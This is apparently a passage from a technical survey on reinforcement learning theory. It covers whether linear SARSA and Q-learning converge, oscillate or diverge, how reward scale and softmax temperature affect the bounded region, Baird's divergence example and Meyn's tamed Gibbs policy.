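A more serious limitation is that δ is the largest error over all states, including those that the agent never visits. In the worst-case problem, the agent that always goes left has no error on its own path, but its estimates for C and E are both wrong by 3. Young and Sutton point out that most practical algorithms cannot control this maximum. On the other hand, Bertsekas reports that the bounds are often conservative in experiments, where a few rounds usually bring most of the eventual improvement.

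Bertsekas favours aggregation, which makes the policies converge. It groups states and solves a smaller decision problem whose states are the groups. In TD methods, projection onto the features can lower the estimate for one state when the target for another rises, and Bertsekas identifies this as the fundamental reason for oscillation. Aggregation cannot do this because it only takes averages with non-negative weights.

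The resulting policy may still be poor. In the oscillating version of Young and Sutton's problem, if states that share a weight form a group and both states in a group have equal importance, solving the smaller problem gives estimates of 1.33 for B and 0.67 for C, whatever the agent does. The oscillation stops, and the agent always goes left from then on.

### What bounded weights still provide

The reply to this criticism is that Gordon presented boundedness only as a first step. Later steps do depend on it. Gopalan and Thoppe can describe the long-run behaviour only for runs in which the weights stay bounded, and if the estimates grow without limit, δ does too. The criticism also doesn't favour exact convergence over boundedness, since a fixed point can produce the worst policy. The critics have found counterexamples and conditional bounds, but no general guarantee that linear SARSA ends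 with a good policy.

### Oscillation and return in deep reinforcement learning

Recent work on neural networks measures performance directly. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) studied proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method that limits how far each update changes the policy. They trained it on seven simulated control tasks with 30 random seeds each, and estimated the return of the policies produced during training from 500 starting states per task. Returns rose and fell during training, and common ways of choosing the final policy, such as keeping the last one, could select a policy considerably worse than the best one.

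Echevarrieta and colleagues recommend testing saved policies on separate episodes, within a limit on computation. When there is enough computation for these tests, the agent doesn't have to settle on a good policy, as long as it reaches one and that policy is saved. In Gopalan and Thoppe's example, all three DQN runs began with the optimal policy, so this method would have recovered it. The method is less useful when an agent has to perform well while it learns.

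Evaluating each policy for longer may prevent some of the drops. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) compares PPO with SV-PPO, a variant that evaluates each policy for longer, on a grid world with four rooms. PPO's value network began to overestimate states along one wall, and PPO's performance later collapsed. At the end of training, its policy was still weak in one room. SV-PPO changed its target policy only 40 times and reached the optimal policy. This fits Perkins and Precup's idea of finishing an evaluation before changing the policy, although a single grid world is limited evidence.

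In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) adjust the temperature instead. They prove that if two sets of value estimates differ by at most κ times the temperature, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two softmax policies, a standard measure of how much they differ, is at most 2κ. Their method raises the temperature in states where two value networks disagree and lowers it as they come to agree, whereas the convergence theorems for linear SARSA require a policy that stays smooth throughout. On 18 control tasks, the method made policies from separate training runs far more alike and cut the variance of their returns by about half, but needed modestly more training data. These results concern differences between runs, which need not come from oscillation within a run.

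These studies show that return must be measured separately from the weights. The drops in return may not come from crossing the boundary between two greedy regions, because neural networks have other sources of instability. *Moments Matter* (2026) notes that slight changes in a network's policy parameters can cause disproportionately large changes in behaviour and sudden drops in return. Even a small region of weights can therefore contain policies that perform very differently.

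## How reward scale sets the size of the region

Gordon's theorem does not give the size of the region. When every reward in a problem becomes ten times smaller, every policy's TD fixed point moves ten times closer to the origin. The region also shrinks tenfold under an epsilon-greedy policy, but under a softmax policy it can shrink by more than that, and below some reward scale it can shrink to a single point.

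### Multiplying every reward by a constant

Compare two SARSA agents that use the same step sizes and the same random numbers. The second agent's rewards and initial weights are c times those of the first, for some c > 0. As long as its weights remain c times as large and both agents take the same actions, its TD error is

cr + γx(s′, a′)ᵀ(cw) − x(s, a)ᵀ(cw) = c[r + γx(s′, a′)ᵀw − x(s, a)ᵀw].

The second agent's update is then also c times as large, so its weights stay c times as large. We still have to check whether the two agents take the same actions.

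Multiplying all the estimates by a positive constant c does not change which one is highest, so an epsilon-greedy policy chooses actions with the same probabilities. The run with scaled rewards is therefore an exact copy of the original at a different scale. If Gordon's rewards are −0.2 and −0.1 instead of −2 and −1, the weights circulate between roughly −0.15 and −0.105 instead of between −1.5 and −1.05, and the policy switches in the same episodes. The chattering would continue even if the rewards were a million times smaller.

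A softmax policy depends on the estimates divided by the temperature. Since cq/τ = q/(τ/c), the second agent at temperature τ acts like the first agent at temperature τ/c. So a run with rewards multiplied by c at temperature τ is c times a run with the original rewards at temperature τ/c. Apart from the size of the numbers, dividing the rewards by ten has the same effect as multiplying the temperature by ten. (If the algorithm projects the weights onto a ball, the radius of the ball has to change by the factor c too.)

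The same holds for smooth policies in general. Weights have the units of reward, and the policy's Lipschitz constant L bounds the change in probability per unit of weight, so the product L · r_max has no units. A condition for SARSA to converge can therefore depend on L and r_max only through this product, unless it involves something else measured in units of reward, such as a projection radius.

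In the smoothed two-weight example, the region can shrink to a point as rewards get smaller. The example has no rewards, but fixed points are proportional to rewards, so we can multiply its fixed points by c instead. Near the origin, the mean update changes the distance from the origin at a rate of (0.5ck − 1) times that distance. For k = 10, the weights circulate if c is above 0.2 and return to the origin from nearby if it is below. At c = 0.22, with small steps, they circle the origin at a distance of about 0.06. Under the original, discontinuous policy, the corners of the diamond would be at 0.22. The smooth policy's region therefore shrinks faster than the rewards as c falls toward 0.2, while the diamond shrinks in proportion to them.

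### A bound on the region for any Lipschitz constant

In Theorem 4.4 of their 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues bound the region in terms of L · r_max. They analyse SARSA with a policy update at every step and a projection onto a ball of radius C_Γ. Their assumptions are these:

- The policy has a finite Lipschitz constant L, which may be large.
- Every policy that the weights can produce, or approach in the limit, gives each action a positive probability, and the agent's visits under it settle to long-run frequencies.
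- The features are linearly independent, and the feature matrix X has norm 1, so it never lengthens a vector.
- The step sizes are c_α/(t + t₀)^ν, with 0 < ν ≤ 1 and a large enough t₀.
- The ball contains every policy's TD fixed point.
- The rewards are small enough that a constant L_w, defined below, is less than 1.

An epsilon-softmax policy meets the second condition at any temperature, provided that the visits settle when the agent acts at random.

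Recall that F(w) is the TD fixed point of the policy that the weights w produce. The constant L_w limits how fast this target moves when the weights move:

‖F(w) − F(w′)‖ ≤ L_w ‖w − w′‖.

Zhang and colleagues derive it from F(w) = −A(w)⁻¹b(w). If U bounds the size of the inverse matrices, then

L_w = (k₁U² + k₂U) L r_max,

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the features and on how strongly the visiting frequencies respond to the policy. The first term comes from changes in A and the second from changes in b. When L_w is below 1, F is a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, w\_\*.

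The theorem states that the average distance between the weights and w\_\* falls to at most

R\_\* = 6√2 L_w (1 + 4C_Γ) / (η(1 − L_w)),

plus a term that goes to zero. Here η is (1 − γ) times the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀDX under any of the policies. It is the same minimum pull that appears as c in Melo and colleagues' proof.

The proof tracks the distance between the weights and their moving target F(w). Each update pulls the weights towards the target at a rate of at least η, but it also changes the policy, which moves the target by up to L_w times the length of the step. Inside the ball, no step is longer than α(r_max + 4C_Γ). The distance stops shrinking where the two effects balance, which is at 2L_w(r_max + 4C_Γ)/η in the recursion that Zhang and colleagues derive. Loose inequalities then raise the 2 to 6√2, or about 8.5. The 1 in the formula for R\_\* replaces r_max, so the formula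 as printed assumes that no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value.

The region's size depends on the projection radius because the proof assumes the worst case, in which every step has the greatest length possible anywhere in the ball and moves the target directly away from the weights. A larger ball therefore gives a larger region, even if the weights never go near the ball's edge.

### When the bound is informative

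Two points in the ball are at most 2C_Γ apart, so the theorem is informative only if R\_\* is smaller than that. Dividing gives

R\_\*/(2C_Γ) = [12√2 L_w / (η(1 − L_w))] · (1 + 4C_Γ)/(4C_Γ).

The paper prints 24√2, but its own definition of R\_\* gives 12√2. The smaller constant makes the theorem stronger because, with a large ball, the bound is informative when L_w is below about η/17 instead of about η/34.

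In the problem with one state and two actions, for example, each action has its own weight, the rewards are 1 and −1, and we take γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The smallest eigenvalue of XᵀDX is then 0.05, so η = 0.005. For an epsilon-softmax policy, the exact value of L_w is 8.1/τ.

| Temperature | L_w | C_Γ | R\_\* | 2C_Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00081 | 100 | 552 | 200 |
| 50,000 | 0.00016 | 100 | 110 | 200 |
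| 50,000 | 0.00016 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| 500,000 | 0.000016 | 100 | 11 | 200 |

The bound becomes informative at a temperature of about 27,500. No action value in this problem exceeds 10 in magnitude, so at that temperature the agent chooses each action with probability 0.500 to three decimal places. If the rewards were 0.001 and −0.001 instead, a temperature of 27.5 would be enough, but the policy would be just as close to random.

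For the same problem, Gordon's argument gives a radius of 31 around the origin, at any temperature and without a projection ball. This radius is proportional to the rewards, and it does not shrink as the temperature rises because the argument does not use the smoothness of the policy. R\_\* does shrink, but it depends on the size of the projection ball.

Unlike Gordon's theorem, Theorem 4.4 gives a rate. For ν below 1, the remaining term is of order t^(−ν/2) log t. For ν = 1, it is of order t^(−1/2) log t if c_α η is above 3, but only t^(−c_α η/6) log t otherwise. In the one-state problem, the faster rate requires c_α above 600. With c_α = 1, the exponent is −0.0008, so the guaranteed progress is negligible. Because the theorem bounds only an average over runs, it also holds for ν of 1/2 or less, which violates the Robbins–Monro conditions.

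Zhang and colleagues consider the contrast between SARSA and linear Q-learning their most important contribution. In Baird's example, the weights of Q-learning can grow without bound, so with projection they can reach every part of the ball, however large it is. On problems where L_w is small enough, SARSA's weights eventually stay in a small part of the ball.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their result concerns only the size of the weights, so it does not answer Sutton's question about why chattering should produce good policies. They also note that the region, though small compared with the ball, can be very large compared with other quantities in the problem, and that the theorem does not apply when L · r_max is too large. Even for a table of values, it establishes convergence only to a ball, which they attribute to their method of proof.

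### Gordon's problem at three reward scales

Zhang and colleagues also ran SARSA on Gordon's problem with the rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 4, using an epsilon-softmax policy at temperature 0.01. They plotted the estimated value of the upper action, divided by the multiplier, for a single run with each multiplier. The estimate chattered with the original rewards but not with a multiplier of 0.1. With a multiplier of 4 it still chattered, but the weights did not diverge.

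They tentatively conclude that small enough rewards might give convergence to a fixed point, and that the theorem's limit on the rewards may be sufficient but not necessary. These runs do not test the theorem itself, because they used a constant step size of 0.01, no projection, and a discount factor of 1, for which the formula for η gives zero.

The run with a multiplier of 4 is weak evidence for the second conclusion, because SARSA cannot diverge on this problem at any reward scale. Each update replaces a weight with a weighted average of itself and either another weight or a reward. The weights therefore stay within the range of their starting values and the rewards.

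By the scaling argument, the three curves could have come from runs with the original rewards at temperatures of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.0025, apart from the effect of the initial weights. We still need to explain why a temperature of 0.1 stops the chattering, since the mean updates also lead back to −1.5 from nearby at 0.01.

### Why the chattering stops

The following calculation is not in Zhang and colleagues' paper. Let g = w_U − w_L be the lead of the upper action, and let d be the amount by which the shared weight w_S exceeds the average of the two starting weights. Under an epsilon-softmax policy, the probability of the upper action minus that of the lower one is (1 − ε) tanh(g/2τ). The mean change in the lead per episode is therefore

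α[(1 − ε) tanh(g/2τ) d − g/2].

For a small lead, tanh(g/2τ) is close to g/2τ, and the expression becomes

(αg/2)[(1 − ε)d/τ − 1].

A lead in either direction therefore grows only if d is above the earlier margin, τ/(1 − ε), which is 0.011 at temperature 0.01. Larger leads need a larger d to keep growing, because tanh flattens out.

At −1.5, the only resting point of the mean updates at any temperature, d is zero, so small leads shrink on average.

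With a constant step size, noise keeps moving d away from zero. Near −1.5, each episode moves the shared weight up or down by about α/2, and the pull towards −1.5 keeps these movements from accumulating. The standard deviation of the shared weight is 0.35√α. The starting weights follow some of its movements, which leaves a standard deviation of 0.29√α for d. Multiplying the rewards by c multiplies this noise by c but leaves the margin unchanged, so for ε = 0.1

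noise/margin = 0.26 c√α/τ.

The table applies this formula at temperature 0.01.

| Reward multiplier | Step size | Noise in d | Margin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.115 | 0.011 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.011 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0029 | 0.011 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0029 | 0.011 | 0.26 |

With the original rewards, d is above the margin about a third of the time, and any small lead that noise has produced then starts to grow. If the lower action is ahead, the agent chooses it more often, which raises the shared weight and therefore d, so the lead keeps growing. The weights then climb away from −1.5, as they do under an epsilon-greedy policy. If the upper action is ahead, the shared weight falls and the lead soon shrinks again.

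With a multiplier of 0.1, the margin is almost four standard deviations away. By this estimate d exceeds it in fewer than one episode in 10,000, and then only briefly, so an ordinary run shows no chattering.

Reducing the step size has the same effect as reducing the rewards, but the step size has to shrink by the square of the factor, so dividing it by 100 lowers the ratio of noise to margin as much as dividing the rewards by 10. The noise falls to the size of the margin only when the step size reaches about 0.0015, which explains why the chattering in *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* took time to disappear.

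An epsilon-greedy policy corresponds to a temperature of zero, so its margin is also zero. Any positive d lets a lead grow, and smaller rewards or steps cannot bring the noise below that margin. This agrees with the scaling argument but leaves open whether the weights eventually stop moving under decaying steps.

The calculation compares typical noise with a margin that applies to small leads, so it does not predict exactly when chattering starts or how often it occurs. It also does not show that the weights converge at a multiplier of 0.1, where they still fluctuate in a noise ball around −0.15 because the step size is constant.

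Some kinds of chattering don't depend on noise. In the smoothed two-weight example with ck above 2, the mean updates drive the weights away from the fixed point. Smaller rewards would stop this motion, while smaller steps would only slow it.

### Small rewards can give exact convergence

The corrected proof by Melo and colleagues supports Zhang and colleagues' first conclusion. Their condition for convergence to a point is λ < c, where λ = c_A ρ + c_b. Both c_A and c_b are proportional to L. A does not depend on the rewards, but b is proportional to them, and so are c_b and ρ, the radius of the ball that contains the fixed point. Both terms of λ are therefore proportional to L · r_max, while c depends on neither L nor the rewards. So for any finite L, the weights converge to a point with probability one if the rewards are small enough.

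Melo and colleagues state the theorem as a limit on L. Their 2008 condition could not be restated as a limit on the size of the rewards, because it contained the largest change in A over all weights, which stays the same when the rewards shrink. Zhang and colleagues, writing before the correction, concluded that the analysis needed a small L however small the rewards were. They noted that Perkins and Precup's version did not have this limitation, because its contraction factor is proportional to L times the size of the rewards.

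They made the same criticism of Zou and colleagues, whose smoothness condition contains L(r_max + 2R), where R is the projection radius. If R stays fixed, smaller rewards cannot make this expression small. But the projection ball only has to contain the fixed point, and the bound on the fixed point's length is proportional to r_max. R can therefore shrink in proportion to the rewards, which makes the whole expression proportional to L · r_max. The criticism still applies to the very large balls that, according to Zhang and colleagues, practitioners usually choose.

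Zhang and colleagues' own constants lead to a stronger conclusion than the one they draw. Let e = w − w\_\*. The mean update is A(w)(w − F(w)), because F(w) is the point where the current policy's mean update is zero. Since F(w\_\*) = w\_\*,

eᵀA(w)(w − F(w)) = eᵀA(w)e + eᵀA(w)[F(w\_\*) − F(w)] ≤ −η‖e‖² + 2L_w‖e‖².

The factor of 2 appears because A(w) at most doubles a vector's length when X has norm 1. If L_w is below η/2, the mean update always has a component towards w\_\*, and the distance to w\_\* shrinks exponentially along the solutions of the differential equation. SARSA then converges to w\_\* with probability one under Robbins–Monro step sizes, by the argument Melo and colleagues use.

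Theorem 4.4 confines the weights to less than the whole projection ball only when L_w is below about η/17, which is well inside this range. So whenever the theorem restricts the weights at all, SARSA with such step sizes converges to the centre of the region. In the one-state problem, this argument gives exact convergence above a temperature of 3,240, while the region becomes smaller than the projection ball only above 27,500. The size of R\_\* therefore comes from the proof and does not measure how far the weights chatter.

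For larger rewards, these arguments do not show convergence to a point, and the only general bound on the region is a radius like Gordon's, which grows in proportion to the rewards.

### Why shrinking the rewards is not a free remedy

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant to make SARSA converge changes how a softmax agent acts on its estimates, even though it does not change which policies are optimal. Suppose the agent knows that one action is better than another by 1. At a temperature of 0.01 and with ε = 0.1, the reward multiplier has the following effect.

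| Reward multiplier | Difference divided by temperature | Probability of the better action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.52 |

The first tenfold reduction in rewards barely affects performance, because the difference between action values is still ten times the temperature. With further reductions, the agent's choices depend less and less on what it has learned. A designer can compensate by lowering the temperature in proportion to the rewards, but by the scaling argument this restores the original run, including any chattering.

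Zhang and colleagues scaled the rewards in their experiment only to obtain problems with rewards of different sizes. They advise against artificially scaling rewards down when the theorem does not apply.

In Gordon's problem, the smaller rewards stop the oscillation but do not produce a good policy. Measured in the original rewards, the agent's average return near the tie is −1.5, compared with −1.05 for an epsilon-greedy policy that favours the lower action.

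The guarantees also require rewards far smaller than those in Gordon's problem. For the one-state problem with γ = 0.99 and rewards of 1 and −1, the corrected theorem requires a temperature above two million. At a temperature of 1, the rewards would have to be smaller in magnitude than about half a millionth. The actual threshold may be much less strict, but a designer usually cannot compute it, as with L₀.

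### Reward scale in deep reinforcement learning

With neural networks, the scaling argument still applies to some of the equations but not to whole training runs. *POISE* (2026) works out the scaling for two widely used actor-critic methods. In TD3, whose policy is deterministic, multiplying the rewards and value estimates by c multiplies the training targets by c. In soft actor-critic (SAC), which gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly, this holds only if the weight on the bonus (the temperature) is also multiplied by c. *POISE* notes that these results concern the loss the networks minimise and do not make training or the resulting return independent of reward scale. For example, a network's initial outputs do not grow with the rewards.

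In practice, the effect can be large. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) trained agents on Catch, a simple game, with rewards multiplied by different constants. Luo corrected the scores for the multiplier, so 0 means random play and 1 means the best possible play. With rewards 1,000 times as large, the actor-critic method A2C scored 0.002. Adding PopArt, which normalises the value targets, raised the score to 0.996. With very small rewards, both versions scored close to zero, so PopArt fixed the failure only for large rewards. Disco103, a learning rule found by automated search, scored at least 0.8 on multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo repeatedly reset the rule's internal memory to zero, it reached that score only on multipliers from 1 to 1,000.

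Smaller rewards can also help. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained agents to adjust a setting of an evolutionary algorithm while it ran. Dividing the rewards by the problem size helped double DQN find good settings, although its best results came early in training and its performance later became unstable. The same change barely helped PPO. Double DQN usually explores with an epsilon-greedy policy. With that kind of policy, reward scale would make no difference in linear SARSA if the initial weights were scaled to match. The benefit must therefore come from other parts of the method, such as the network and its optimiser.

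Many methods avoid the issue by dividing returns by their standard deviation, which cancels any constant factor. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that standard policy-gradient learning then does not depend on the reward scale. But normalisation can also cause instability. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, found that when almost all answers to a question earn the same reward, the standard deviation becomes very small, so dividing by it greatly magnifies the remaining differences.

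## Whether Q-learning also stays in a bounded region

Gordon's proof that SARSA stays bounded depends on the matrix A(w) in the mean update A(w)w + b(w) being negative definite for every policy the agent can follow. In Q-learning, A can fail to be negative definite, and the weights can then grow without bound even when every reward is zero. If the agent acts almost greedily, A is again negative definite and the weights stay bounded, but this does not establish whether they converge or to what values.

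### Two policies in one update

Let x be the features of the current state-action pair and x′ the features of the next pair in the target. For any vector v,

vᵀAv = γ E[(xᵀv)(x′ᵀv)] − E[(xᵀv)²].

In SARSA, x′ belongs to the state–action pair the agent visits next, so in the long run x′ᵀv has the same mean square as xᵀv. The first term is then at most γ times the second, and vᵀAv is at most −(1 − γ)E[(xᵀv)²].

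In Q-learning, x′ belongs to the greedy action, which the agent may rarely take, so the mean square of x′ᵀv can be larger than that of xᵀv, and the first term can outweigh the second.

One state, two actions and one weight are enough to show this. Let the actions have features 1 and 2, so their estimated values are w and 2w. When w is positive, the second action is greedy and the target contains γ · 2w. If γ = 0.9 and the agent picks each action half the time,

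A = ½ · 1 · (1.8 − 1) + ½ · 2 · (1.8 − 2) = 0.2.

The estimate for the first action is below its target, and correcting it raises the shared weight, which raises the target again. Updates to the second action lower the weight, but less strongly. Under an epsilon-greedy policy, the second action gets more of the updates, and A becomes 0.6ε − 0.4 for positive weights, which is negative when ε is below 2/3.

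### Baird's example

Baird published the standard example of divergence in 1995. It has seven states and two actions. The first action always leads to state 7, and the second leads to one of states 1 to 6 with equal probability. Every reward is zero, so every true value is zero.

*Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* gives a version with 14 weights. The estimate for the first action is 2wᵢ + w₁₄ in state i, for i from 1 to 6, and w₇ + 2w₁₄ in state 7. Each estimate for the second action is a single weight. The features can represent any values because they are linearly independent and there are as many weights as state-action pairs.

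Baird's agent takes the first action with probability 1/7, whatever its estimates, and therefore visits all seven states equally often. Suppose γ = 0.99, w₁₄ = 1 and every other weight is zero. The first action then has an estimated value of 1 in states 1 to 6 and 2 in state 7. In each of the first six states, its TD error is 0.99 · 2 − 1 = 0.98, which raises w₁₄. In state 7, the error is 1.98 − 2 = −0.02, which the update multiplies by the feature's value of 2. One update in each state therefore raises w₁₄ by 6 · 0.98 − 2 · 0.02 = 5.84 times the step size.

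The other weights change too, but not enough to stop the growth. By direct calculation, A has a direction in which the mean updates double the weights about every 52 steps at a step size of 0.1. The first action stays greedy as the weights grow. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

Baird's example uses a fixed exploration policy. Meyn added a reward of 10 in state 7 and ran the same problem with an epsilon-greedy policy. With ε = 0.5, the estimates converged for γ = 0.95 and diverged for γ = 0.99. With smaller values of ε, they also converged for γ = 0.99. After ten million steps with ε = 0.05, the averaged weights gave a value of 1,003 for the first action in state 7, compared with a true value of 1,000. Very small values of ε slow learning because the pull towards the solution becomes weak in some directions.

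### The tamed Gibbs policy

Meyn proved that Q-learning stays bounded under an epsilon-softmax policy with a particular temperature rule, which he calls the tamed Gibbs policy. In the version used by *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²*, the temperature is

τ(w) = max(1, ‖w‖)/κ₀,

where κ₀ is a constant that the designer chooses. With κ₀ = 100, the temperature is 0.01 for weights of length 1 or less and 0.5 for weights of length 50.

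Outside the unit ball, the estimates divided by the temperature are κ₀x(s, a)ᵀw/‖w‖, which depend only on the direction of w. Doubling all the weights therefore leaves the policy unchanged, as it would with an epsilon-greedy policy. Unlike an epsilon-greedy policy, the tamed policy changes continuously with the weights, and its sensitivity to them falls in proportion to 1/‖w‖.

The proofs need this because a change in the policy changes A(w), and the mean update multiplies A(w) by w. Under a softmax policy with a fixed temperature, a small change in large weights can therefore change the mean update by an arbitrarily large amount. Under the tamed policy, the factor 1/‖w‖ cancels the length of w, so the mean update is Lipschitz continuous everywhere.

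### Why nearly greedy behaviour pulls the weights back

Smoothness alone doesn't stop divergence. The inward pull comes from the agent's data. If the agent always acted greedily, the action in Q-learning's target would be the agent's own next action, and Q-learning would be SARSA. Meyn treats exploration as a disturbance of this case. Under an epsilon-greedy policy, the disturbance adds εγ E[x(x′ − x″)ᵀ] to SARSA's matrix, where x′ belongs to the greedy next action and x″ to an exploratory one. Bounding it gives

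vᵀAv ≤ −[(1 − γ) − γ√(ε/(1 − ε))] E[(xᵀv)²].

The bracket is positive, and A is negative definite, if

ε < (1 − γ)² / [(1 − γ)² + γ²].

This limit is severe, and a shorter argument, which is not in the paper, relaxes it a good deal. The agent takes the greedy action with probability at least 1 − ε, so the mean square of x′ᵀv is at most 1/(1 − ε) times that of xᵀv. Putting this into the formula for vᵀAv gives

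vᵀAv ≤ −[1 − γ/√(1 − ε)] E[(xᵀv)²],

which is negative for every ε below 1 − γ². The table compares both limits with the largest ε that keeps the one-weight example bounded.

| Discount factor | Meyn's limit on ε | 1 − γ² | One-weight example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Any ε |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.0028 | 0.098 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.020 | 0.078 |

The tamed policy also departs from the greedy action because it is a softmax. At temperature τ with n actions, the average estimated value of its selected action is at most τ log n below the maximum. Here τ = ‖w‖/κ₀, so this bound grows in proportion to ‖w‖, and the shortfall weakens the inward pull by at most a constant times ‖w‖²/κ₀. The pull is also of order ‖w‖², so some of it remains if κ₀ is large enough.

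Some exploration is still necessary, because without it the pull can vanish in some directions, as it can for SARSA.

Liu and colleagues explain the policy differently, saying that standard policies become too greedy as the weights grow and exploit errors in their estimates, and that the temperature rule prevents this by maintaining exploration. This is hard to reconcile with the proof, in which greedy behaviour produces the inward pull. Baird's agent is not greedy at all, yet its weights diverge. The temperature rule matters because it keeps a nearly greedy policy smooth.

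Meyn also considers replacing the maximum in the target with the estimate for an action drawn from the agent's policy. The weights then stay bounded for any ε between 0 and 1 and any positive κ₀, so the restrictions on exploration are due to the maximum.

Meyn could not prove boundedness for the epsilon-greedy policy because that policy is discontinuous. But his bound on vᵀAv holds for every greedy policy, and Gopalan and Thoppe proved that the weights stay bounded under this condition. Together, the two results imply that Q-learning with an epsilon-greedy policy also stays bounded if ε is small enough, at least in their idealised setting with independently drawn states.

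### How large the region is

For the tamed policy, the argument leads to one inequality. With h(w) = A(w)w + b(w) for the mean update, there are positive constants β and C such that for every w

wᵀh(w) ≤ −β‖w‖² + C‖w‖.

As in Gordon's argument, the mean update therefore points inwards beyond a fixed radius, here C/β.

An appendix to *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²* shows how the rewards enter C. With |S| states, |A| actions and features no longer than x_max,

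C = |S|²|A| x_max r_max + (|S||A| x_max)²(1 + γ) + β.

Only the first term contains the rewards. If the rewards shrink to zero, the radius C/β stays above 1, whereas Gordon's radius shrinks in proportion to them.

Most of this remainder comes from the method of proof. The second and third terms cover weights inside the unit ball, where the proof cannot use the inequality for A. Outside the ball, only b(w) opposes the pull. Since b(w) is an average of features times rewards, its norm is at most x_max r_max, so the radius can be reduced to the larger of 1 and x_max r_max/β.

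But the region can fail to shrink to zero. In the one-weight example with zero rewards, ε = 0.01 and κ₀ = 100, the two estimates are nearly equal close to w = 0, so the agent chooses each action about half the time, and a small positive weight grows. As it grows, the agent chooses the second action more often, and the growth stops when the probability of that action reaches 2/3, at w = 0.007. The estimates therefore settle at 0.007 and 0.014, although the true values are zero. This offset is proportional to the temperature of 0.01, which sets a separate scale inside the unit ball.

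The pull β can be extremely weak. It is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of E[xxᵀ], which is small when the agent rarely tries some action. In the earlier problem with one state, two actions and a weight for each, with γ = 0.99, Meyn's limit requires ε below 0.0001. With ε = 0.00005, κ₀ has to exceed nine million before the formula gives a positive β. Even for an arbitrarily large κ₀, the radius is about 13 million, while no true value in this problem is larger than 100. The shorter argument with ε = 0.01 reduces the radius to about 40,000.

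### Rates, and a test on Baird's example

Theorem 1 of *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²* turns the inequality into a rate. It requires a small enough ε, a large enough κ₀ and a process in which an agent acting at random can reach every state from every other without a fixed cycle. With step sizes α/(t + t₀), the mean of ‖w_t‖² is at most

B₁‖w₀‖²/(t + t₀)^(B₂α) + B₃,

where B₁, B₂ and B₃ are constants. The first term is the influence of the starting weights, which fades, and B₃ is the size of the region. With step sizes that decay more slowly, as 1/(t + t₀)^ν with ν < 1, the first term falls like the exponential of −(t + t₀)^(1−ν), times a constant in the exponent. The algorithm itself is unmodified, with no projection ball, no regularisation and no separate copy of the weights for the targets.

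In the proof, B₂ is half of β, so a weak pull also makes the guaranteed rate very slow. In the problem with one state and two actions, B₂ is below 4 × 10⁻⁸. With the same constants, the root-mean-square length of the weights is eventually at most about six times C/β.

The paper also reports a test on a form of Baird's example, with γ = 0.99, a constant step size of 0.1, κ₀ = 100 and ε = 0.1. In 10 runs of 1,500 steps, the squared length of the weights stayed bounded.

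This test is weak support for the theorem. At this discount factor, the limit on ε is 0.0001, a thousandth of the value in the test, and even the limit of 1 − γ² is only 0.02. The theorem also assumes decaying step sizes. More seriously, every action in this form of the problem leads to state 7. Once an agent following these transitions reaches state 7, it never leaves, so it stops updating the six states that cause the divergence. In Meyn's version of the features, the two actions in state 7 share no weight, so Q-learning in that state would behave as it does with a table, whatever the policy. Meyn's runs, in which the agent keeps returning to the other states, are better evidence that less exploration prevents divergence.

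Liu and colleagues later strengthened the guarantee with their extension of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem. The rates given earlier for weights approaching a ball all apply to Q-learning under the tamed policy. The conditions on ε and κ₀ are the same, and the paper explicitly requires linearly independent features. Meyn's result, which gives no rate, allows step sizes with any ν above 1/2, while the new rates require ν above 2/3.

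Liu and colleagues conjecture that other smooth approximations of the greedy policy might work as well as the softmax if they become less sharp as the weights grow. One example is adding Gaussian noise to the estimates before choosing the action with the highest estimate.

### Whether the equation has a solution

If Q-learning converges with vanishing step sizes, its limit has to solve the projected Bellman equation, h(w) = 0. For decades researchers did not know whether this equation had a solution outside special cases.

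Under a fixed exploration policy, the projected Bellman equation for Q-learning may have no solution. In *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, Mehta and Meyn (2026) classify the possibilities for a single weight and non-negative features. There may be one solution, which the weight approaches from any starting value; two solutions, with the weight diverging if it starts beyond one of them; or no solution. They produce all three cases by varying the features and costs in one problem with a discount factor of 0.9.

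The one-weight example shows the two bad cases. Let both actions pay the same reward, +1 or −1, with γ = 0.9.

| Reward | Each action half the time | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | No solution; the weight grows without bound | 5.74 |
| −1 | −1.30, which attracts, and 7.5, which repels | −5.12 |

With a reward of −1 and equal exploration, a weight that starts above 7.5 grows without bound, even though no true value is positive. When behaviour is nearly greedy, each case has only one solution, and the weight moves towards it. The estimates are still inaccurate, because one weight cannot represent two equal values when the features are 1 and 2.

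Meyn proved that a solution exists for the tamed policy under the conditions that keep the weights bounded. The proof uses Brouwer's theorem, as does the one for SARSA with a continuous policy. Letting κ₀ grow without limit then gives a solution for an epsilon-greedy agent, provided the agent may break ties at random in suitable proportions.

A solution can require random tie-breaking. This happens in the one-weight example if the rewards become +1 for the first action and −1 for the second, with ε = 0.1. When w is positive, the agent mostly takes the second action, and the reward of −1 pushes w down. When w is negative, it mostly takes the first, and the reward of +1 pushes w up, so no nonzero w is a solution. At w = 0 the two actions tie, and the mean update is zero only if the agent takes the first action two-thirds of the time. With decaying step sizes, w settles at zero while the policy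 keeps switching.

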